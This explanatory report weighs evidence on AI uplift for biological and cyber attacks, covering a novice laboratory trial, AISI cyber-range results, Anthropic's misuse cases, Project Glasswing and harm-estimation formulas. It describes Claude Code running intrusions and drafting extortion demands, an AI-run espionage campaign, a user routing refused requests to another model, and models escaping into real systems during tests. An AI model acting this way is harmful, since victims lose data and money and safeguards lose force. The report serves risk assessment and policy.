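Anthropic found Mythos 5 too weak at generating original ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts in developing new weapons. It thought the model could still speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances. One of its trials used five teams, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled AI user. Anthropic describes an internet-only comparison group for its parallel chemistry trial but not for this one. Without such a group, it is hard to tell how much the model added to what each team could have done without it.

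In August 2026, Anthropic went further, saying publicly that its assessments showed Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, and gave this as its reason for the model's strict biology safeguards. The claim is best supported for malicious actors who are already experts. For beginners, Anthropic says it can no longer rule out significant help, which is reason enough for caution but does not measure how much the model would help them.

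Anthropic also concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the specialists needed for a new weapon. Outsiders have begun to examine these judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company's assessment depends heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for this threshold since May 2026. Trials with human participants are more realistic, but they are slow, and a company that releases models every few months may struggle to keep up.

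### The laboratory trial

Earlier laboratory experiments were short or involved ten people or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

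The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as of June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. In the last weeks, they could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The companies' safety classifiers were off, and everyone had received four hours of training in using AI.

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Five tasks, which used a harmless virus, together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three.

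Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, and the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Because so few people finished, the trial had little power to detect an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The researchers later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

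Other measures leaned towards a modest benefit:

- In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.
- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, although this did not lead to more people finishing.
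- Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The pooled estimate is more informative than the main result but less reliable, because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It still makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using these models on a single task of this kind. It cannot show what would happen over a whole project, where one step that nobody can complete would make gains on the other steps useless. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which most people managed even without it.

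The trial also shows that a model's score on a knowledge test is a poor guide to how much practical help it gives. People in the AI group could consult OpenAI's o3 every day, and it had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the VCT. Yet when they were assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

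This result may not hold for current AI. The models tested were more than a year older than today's best, and better models and specialised software can reduce the kind of mistakes they made with DNA sequences. Participants also had limited skill in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

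In other ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through. A novice who succeeded in all five tasks would not have shown that they could set up a laboratory or complete a real project alone. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it.

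### What Anthropic has seen its customers do

Experiments cannot show whether anyone outside them is trying to misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used its Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it knew of no private company that had published such evidence before. All five cases involved working scientists, whose names, institutions and countries Anthropic withheld. It did not claim that any of them intended harm.

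Two cases concerned research that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, a service gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic discovered this after its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models because of the safeguards on its stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help, such as with data analysis and study design.

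In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as capable of helping with known weapons. The proposal aimed to understand how a virus could be weakened, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The classifier did not block it.

The last two cases concerned venom and toxin research with largely medical aims, such as new painkillers, and both projects belonged to state-supported research programmes. In one, the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it let most of this work through, as intended.

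Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, but most were "ordinary civilian science" and only some had notable dual-use potential, so 35 is not a count of suspected weapons projects. The activity shows that scientists at these institutions want American AI models enough to get around access restrictions, but not what they would use them for. A scientist might well evade a regional block just to get Claude's help with grant applications.

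These cases provide evidence that no laboratory trial can, but they are a poor measure of uplift. Anthropic selected them as notable examples, and nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. None of the biology cases involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models, so they cannot confirm the company's August statement about what Fable 5 could do. In the chikungunya case, the service's developer arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Where a substitute of similar quality exists, Claude adds less than the conversations would suggest, and its refusals provide less protection.

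Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat to which Claude contributes. Outsiders can do little to check its account while the names and details remain secret. The users it describes already had training, colleagues and institutional support, unlike the lone amateur who features in many discussions of AI and bioweapons.

### Do skill, materials and equipment remain the obstacle?

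Sceptics argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle to biological attacks. An attacker needs hands-on skill, suitable materials and a working laboratory, and a chatbot supplies none of these. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argued in 2024 that early alarm about AI and bioweapons went beyond the evidence. Its case was strong given the experiments available that year, since neither RAND nor OpenAI had found a significant effect.

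The laboratory trial supports much of the sceptics' argument. Hong and colleagues gave novices materials, equipment, eight weeks and some of the best AI models available at the time, and about 95% of the novices still failed to complete the core tasks. An amateur working in secret would also have to solve problems that the researchers had solved for their participants, such as getting materials and equipment. The trial cannot show whether AI helps with those problems.

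The trial gives some evidence that hands-on skill doesn't always have to come from a teacher. The researchers had expected novices to struggle to grow human cells, which requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet group succeeded without any AI. For this skill, tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than expected, though AI was not the main reason. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected, and assembling DNA was hard partly because the models gave wrong information. Better models could correct that kind of failure even if novices' hands-on skill did not improve.

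Anthropic also replies that an AI assistant, unlike a library, can respond when something goes wrong. A website cannot suggest why a particular experiment failed, and the internet is full of contradictory advice. The VCT scores show that models are increasingly good at this kind of troubleshooting. But in a mid-2025 trial, novices mostly could not make use of it, and researchers have not published a trial of similar size with the models of 2026.

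The sceptical argument is weakest for trained people. Someone who works in a well-equipped laboratory already has equipment and basic skill, but may lack time or knowledge from a neighbouring specialty. Planning trials suggest that newer models can supply some of that. Laboratory evidence is also thinnest for trained people, because the published trials of practical work have concentrated on novices. However, there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and most have no wish to hurt anyone.

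The evidence therefore supports different levels of concern about novices and experts. AI clearly improves novices' written answers, but in 2025 its effect on their laboratory work was modest at most, and nobody has properly measured it since. There is reasonable evidence that AI improves experts' plans and saves them time, but almost none on whether it leads to success in the laboratory. A second trial, using current models and including some participants with laboratory training, would do more to settle the dispute than another record score on a knowledge test.

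## How much does AI help attackers in cyberspace, and could it be catastrophic?

An AI model's cyber ability is easier to test than its biological ability because researchers can let the model attack a simulated company network. The simulation behaves much like a real network, and a break-in there hurts nobody. Researchers can repeat the attack many times and see immediately whether it succeeded.

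By December 2026, tests had shown that the best models could break into a well-protected network without human help when their safeguards were off and no defender responded. Known AI-assisted attacks have done much less damage than that ability would suggest, and people disagree about how long this will last.

### The test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

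AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model starts with some access and has to reach a goal. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It completed 22 on average, against 16 for the next best model. Another range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete that range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the result is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

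| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

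*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (The Decoder and Shah, 2026) reports AISI's May figures, which show quick progress against easy targets. The early ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

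AISI made Zero Energy much harder than its earlier ranges. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to build the network of a fictional research company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had no deliberate way in, unlike earlier ranges, so the models had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about. Their only instruction was to take control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

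GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

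Several test conditions helped the models, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- Safeguards: the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could get them to do.
- Defenders: automated protection software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- Starting point: the models began with a connection to the network but no login details. An error in AISI's setup then let them reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
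- The network: it was small and had no cloud services or real users. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.

Because of the setup error, the models skipped a stage that AISI had intended to test, although they still had to defeat the hardened systems inside. AISI also thinks the models could do better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering them.

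The lack of defenders probably matters most. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, but success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular saw a "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A bank with a security team on duty all night may therefore be much safer than Zero Energy was. The caveat is less reassuring for a school or small clinic without such a team.

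OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests the second ability almost directly, and AISI said its results supported the rating. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates one level lower, failed every attempt.

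AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. This gap would be serious in biology, where a novice has to turn a model's advice into laboratory work. It matters less in cyber, because a model that carries out the whole attack leaves little for the person to do. A novice's main difficulty would be getting access to such a model without its safeguards. OpenAI reported that in its own tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

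### What attackers have done so far

Two of the most detailed public accounts of AI-run attacks came from Anthropic in 2025. In August it described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code carried out much of the intrusion, helped decide which data to take and drafted the extortion demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

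In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic did not name the victims, which makes its estimate of AI's share hard to verify.

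The harm in both cases was stolen data and extortion. Neither account describes deaths or damage to physical equipment.

Official statements from autumn 2026 give a wider but less detailed picture. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates in late September, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

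These statements are compatible because attackers can use AI in a growing share of their work before the total number of successful attacks rises, and investigators need time to work out which incidents involved AI. Some intrusions, especially those by spies, may stay hidden for months.

How the new attacks work matters more for safeguards than how much they have increased. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are running security-testing software with cheap open models, or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers. Press reports have linked one such program to an attack that compromised the European Commission. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, though AI did make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

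The attacks known so far do not resemble Zero Energy, where models did original research to defeat strong protections. This is partly reassuring, because basic precautions still work against the attacks organisations face. But a refusal by GPT-6.2 Astra does not stop an attacker using an open-weight model, and illegal resellers can weaken a company's checks on its customers.

In accidents during security tests in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic methods. This is some evidence that these skills work outside simulations.

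### Does cyber belong beside biology?

People who would rank cyber risk well below biological risk can point out that cyberattacks have caused very few confirmed deaths compared with even a modest epidemic. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

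One reason for this record is that a cyberattack usually harms people indirectly, by interrupting a service, and staff can often work around that with paper records, backup generators or manual controls. An attack also reveals the flaw it exploited and frightens other owners into fixing it. Most criminals want a ransom rather than destruction, and states have to consider retaliation. On this view, AI will lead to more theft and extortion, which societies already know how to survive.

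If large economic losses count as catastrophic, a cyberattack can cause a catastrophe. In 2017, without the help of modern AI, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, ten times the figure in the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk, although much of the loss was lost business and not damage to property.

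The main argument that cyberattacks could also cause mass casualties is that many could happen at once. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to its neighbours, and a damaged power company can borrow engineers from another region. These arrangements break down if the other hospitals and regions are under attack too. The need for skilled labour used to limit how many targets one group could attack at once, but a model can run in many copies. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, a thousand runs would cost about $168,000. That excludes the cost of getting access to a thousand networks, and real targets may have defenders, but it suggests money would no longer be much of an obstacle.

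Many of the relevant systems are poorly protected. AI has found widespread flaws in the software built into connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could. Geller (2026) treats these discoveries as a sign of continuing weakness in critical infrastructure. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on such infrastructure within two years. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, has raised similar concerns about banking.

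To cause a lasting blackout, an attacker who found a flaw in a device would still have to understand the physical process, get past separate safety equipment and stop engineers from restoring service by hand. The three successes in ten runs of Cooling Tower are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but a simulation without defenders cannot show how long a real city would be without power. There is no good public evidence on whether AI could make a simultaneous attack last long enough to kill thousands.

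The risk that hackers will steal other dangerous technology is a better reason to consider cyber and biology together. A hacker might steal weapons designs, unpublished research on pathogens or the weights of a restricted AI model. A thief with the weights could remove the model's safeguards, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could undo much of the protection against biological misuse. But this risk is mainly a reason for very strong security at a few laboratories and AI companies, and a much weaker reason to refuse cyber help to the public.

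Cyber misuse belongs near the top of a developer's list of risks because attacks are already happening and can cause enormous financial losses, but the case for ranking it equal to biology by possible deaths is much weaker. The two also call for different restrictions. Knowledge of a software flaw is nearly harmless once users have installed a fix, whereas knowledge of how to make a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. Limits on a model's cyber abilities could therefore be temporary, if defenders use the time to fix flaws.

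### Who finds the flaws first, and who fixes them?

Attackers and software owners can use the same model to find the same flaws. If the owners get the model first, software may end up safer than it was before. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, report it, write a fix and persuade every user to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up these later steps.

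Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI will favour attackers for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker can let an AI agent experiment on somebody else's network and lose little if it breaks something. But a hospital that gave an agent the same freedom on its own network might cause an outage.

Project Glasswing provides the best measurements of this race. Anthropic began the project in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, rather than releasing it publicly, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) records more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

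Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and use and which volunteers often maintain. The May figures below for reports and repairs come from a message on the security site Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
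| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the total number of repaired flaws grew more than sixfold, but the number waiting for repair tripled. Anthropic said in May that the repair rate was low because maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days between the report of a flaw and its publication, some had made repairs without announcing them, and many were overloaded. The first reason was much weaker by November. Even if all 629 repairs had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known repair more than five months later.

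VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed list, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers had published a repair, whether or not they had answered Anthropic's report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs to open-source code. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, and neither measures how many users installed the repairs.

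Some of the reports were also wrong or exaggerated, and a volunteer may spend hours finding out that a reported flaw does not exist. By May, independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They found 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as serious. The checked reports may not be typical of those that reach volunteers, because Anthropic sends some reports unchecked when a project asks for them. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine.

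The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in June and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release details. Other critics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If they are right, Glasswing's partners had less of a head start than Anthropic's announcement implied, but the danger would be no smaller, because more than one company would have had such a model.

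VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, which it took as a sign that the danger was overstated. The figure is consistent with that view, but it would also be low if the owners had repaired the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project. It also does not show what would have happened if criminals had had the model first.

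Repairs go faster where an organisation controls its own code and pays people to maintain it. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security service, customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, far more than the volunteers had repaired by then. Horne said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed over a thousand flaws in a month. People's time is now the main constraint, so paying maintainers may protect the public as much as another restriction on a model would. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security, which the company set up in August as it widened defenders' access to a later model.

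Keeping a software flaw secret gives defenders less time to fix it than it used to. Between early September and early November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Other people were finding the same flaws, and attackers could too. Google's security research team, Project Zero, now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if no fix exists, and will cut the period to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow companies and warns users sooner. It also exposes users whose suppliers miss it, especially those who rely on medical devices and industrial equipment that owners seldom update.

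In May Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with safeguards. The defenders' head start lasted about seven months at most. In that time, maintainers fixed roughly one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

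## How can we measure the harm a policy prevents?

By November 2026, maintainers had repaired 629 of the flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software. Nobody knows how much harm the repairs prevented, because nobody knows how many of those flaws criminals would otherwise have exploited. The same difficulty applies to every safeguard, since the harm a policy prevents is the harm that would have happened without it, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened.

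The number of requests a safeguard blocks does not show how much harm it prevents, because that depends on who made the requests and what they did after being refused. Suppose a company refuses a thousand requests about dangerous pathogens. If they all came from students, the company prevented no attack. If one came from a terrorist who then gave up, it may have prevented an epidemic, but not if the terrorist got the same help from a competitor's model. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a criminal who expects a company to monitor accounts may never open one.

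### Choosing a baseline for marginal risk

To measure a model's marginal risk, a developer has to choose a baseline for comparison. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For new biological and chemical weapons, the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. These baselines stay fixed as models improve, so they show how far AI in general has raised the risk. Comparing a new model with those already on the market shows only how much risk one more release would add.

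If developers always use the latest models as the baseline, risk can climb in small steps. Suppose attacks would cause 100 expected deaths a year without AI, and each new model raises the number by 10% over the one before. Every developer could truthfully call its own release a small change, but after ten releases there would be 259 expected deaths a year.

Competition can produce the same result all at once. If three companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own release adds little risk because the other two models will be available anyway. Each company is right about its own release, but the three releases together cause all of the added risk.

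Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

Anthropic has also moved towards comparison with competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with plans it expects to carry out alone and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its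 ability to do safety research.

The new policy has some protection against the small-steps problem. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. These rules make a gradual rise in risk easier to see but set no limit on it.

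Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether a particular safeguard does any good, since a company prevents little harm by refusing to provide what its competitors make freely available. But governments and developers need a different measure, with a baseline that does not change with each release, to decide whether the total danger is acceptable.

### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common way to calculate the harm from misuse. They divide misuse into pathways, each combining a type of attacker with a type of attack, and use the same formula for each:

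**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

The added harm is the result with AI minus the result without it, summed over all pathways. An exposure factor then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, less than 1 for a service limited to approved customers, and possibly more than 1 for an open-weight model.

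An invented example shows how the formula works. Suppose that without AI there are 10 attempts a year at a biological attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15 and the chance of success to 0.2%, expected deaths rise to 300, so AI adds 200. A safeguard that leaves 30% of the added harm prevents the other 70%, or 140 expected deaths a year.

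Nobody knows the real success rates. The table shows what happens if both are ten times lower or ten times higher, with everything else unchanged.

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with AI | Deaths added by AI | Deaths prevented by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 10 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 100 | 300 | 200 | 140 |
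| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

In every row, AI doubles the chance of success and the safeguard removes 70% of the added harm, but the number of deaths it prevents ranges from 14 to 1,400. Two people who agree completely about how well the safeguard works could still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because they started with different guesses about how often attacks succeed.

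Experience would settle the disagreement very slowly. Using the middle row's figures and treating each attempt as independent, the chance of ten years without a successful attack is about 90% if AI did not exist and about 74% with AI and no safeguard. A decade without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had tripled the expected deaths or whether a safeguard had worked.

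The 30% is also uncertain, because it depends on what attackers do once they are blocked. Suppose tests show that a safeguard blocks 90% of the added harm from one company's model. It would prevent 180 deaths a year if attackers had no comparable model to switch to, but only 90 if half the blocked harm returned because they switched to an equally capable model without safeguards.

### What the formula gives for cyber

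Cyber is better suited to trying the formula with real data because attacks happen constantly. Anterola and colleagues start from a baseline of about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who surveyed 27 earlier estimates and combined global cybersecurity spending with surveys of British businesses and American individuals, each scaled up to the world. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. By comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which is better treated as a minimum because many victims report nothing.

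Anterola and colleagues then divide the $500 billion among ten pathways and estimate how much harm public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. The largest item is the theft of login details through deceptive messages. They assume that there would be 80 million attempts a year without AI and that AI would add 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. This calculation covers only the extra attempts. If existing criminals also used the model and their success rate rose from the assumed 10% to 12%, the paper's general formula would give $35.2 billion for this pathway.

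All ten pathways together add $67.9 billion a year. The estimate changes with the form of release and with the baseline:

| How the developer releases the model | Added harm, $100 billion baseline | Added harm, $500 billion baseline | Added harm, $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
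| Public service with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the $1 billion in property damage named in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. Under the central baseline, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to get below that amount. The figure for public release exceeds $1 billion across the whole range, which they consider the calculation's firmest result.

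Comparing the paper's $67.9 billion estimate with the laws' $1 billion threshold is less informative than it appears, because the laws refer to damage from a single incident, whereas the paper adds up a year of mostly small crimes, as its authors acknowledge. About 73% of the total comes from high-volume crimes such as deceptive messages, ordinary malware and ransomware against small firms. By the same method, even a model that never completed a full simulated attack would add about $49.9 billion, so much weaker models would also have failed the $1 billion test for public access.

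Most of the other inputs are assumptions. The paper sets the figures for the ten pathways to total $500 billion and has no measurements to support the exposure factors. For vetted access, it assumes that exposure to the least skilled criminals falls to 0.1% of the public level, and exposure to state-level attackers to 9%. The finding that vetted access might be safe enough largely follows from those assumptions. Even the chance that an attack on a large company succeeds is uncertain. The paper uses 60%, based on Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, but multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4%.

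The model also does not count the ways AI helps defenders. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from the high-volume crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to about $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, about $18.25 billion would remain. The calculation therefore estimates what attackers gain, and a policymaker would need a matching estimate for defenders before deciding whether to restrict an AI model.

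Because the money figures are so uncertain, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold on a test instead. A model would need stronger safeguards once it had completed the whole attack on The Last Ones at least once, within a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts set in advance. The budget matters because models succeed more often with more computing power. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both met this threshold in April 2026. The researchers also propose higher levels for models that find flaws on their own or break into well-protected networks, and those levels are more useful now that GPT-6.2 Astra has defeated Zero Energy.

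### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate expected harm for biology because none of the three terms in the formula can be based on observed frequencies. The number of attempted sophisticated biological attacks is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a whole attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Analysts can correct a wrong cyber estimate with data on actual break-ins, but biology has no comparable record.

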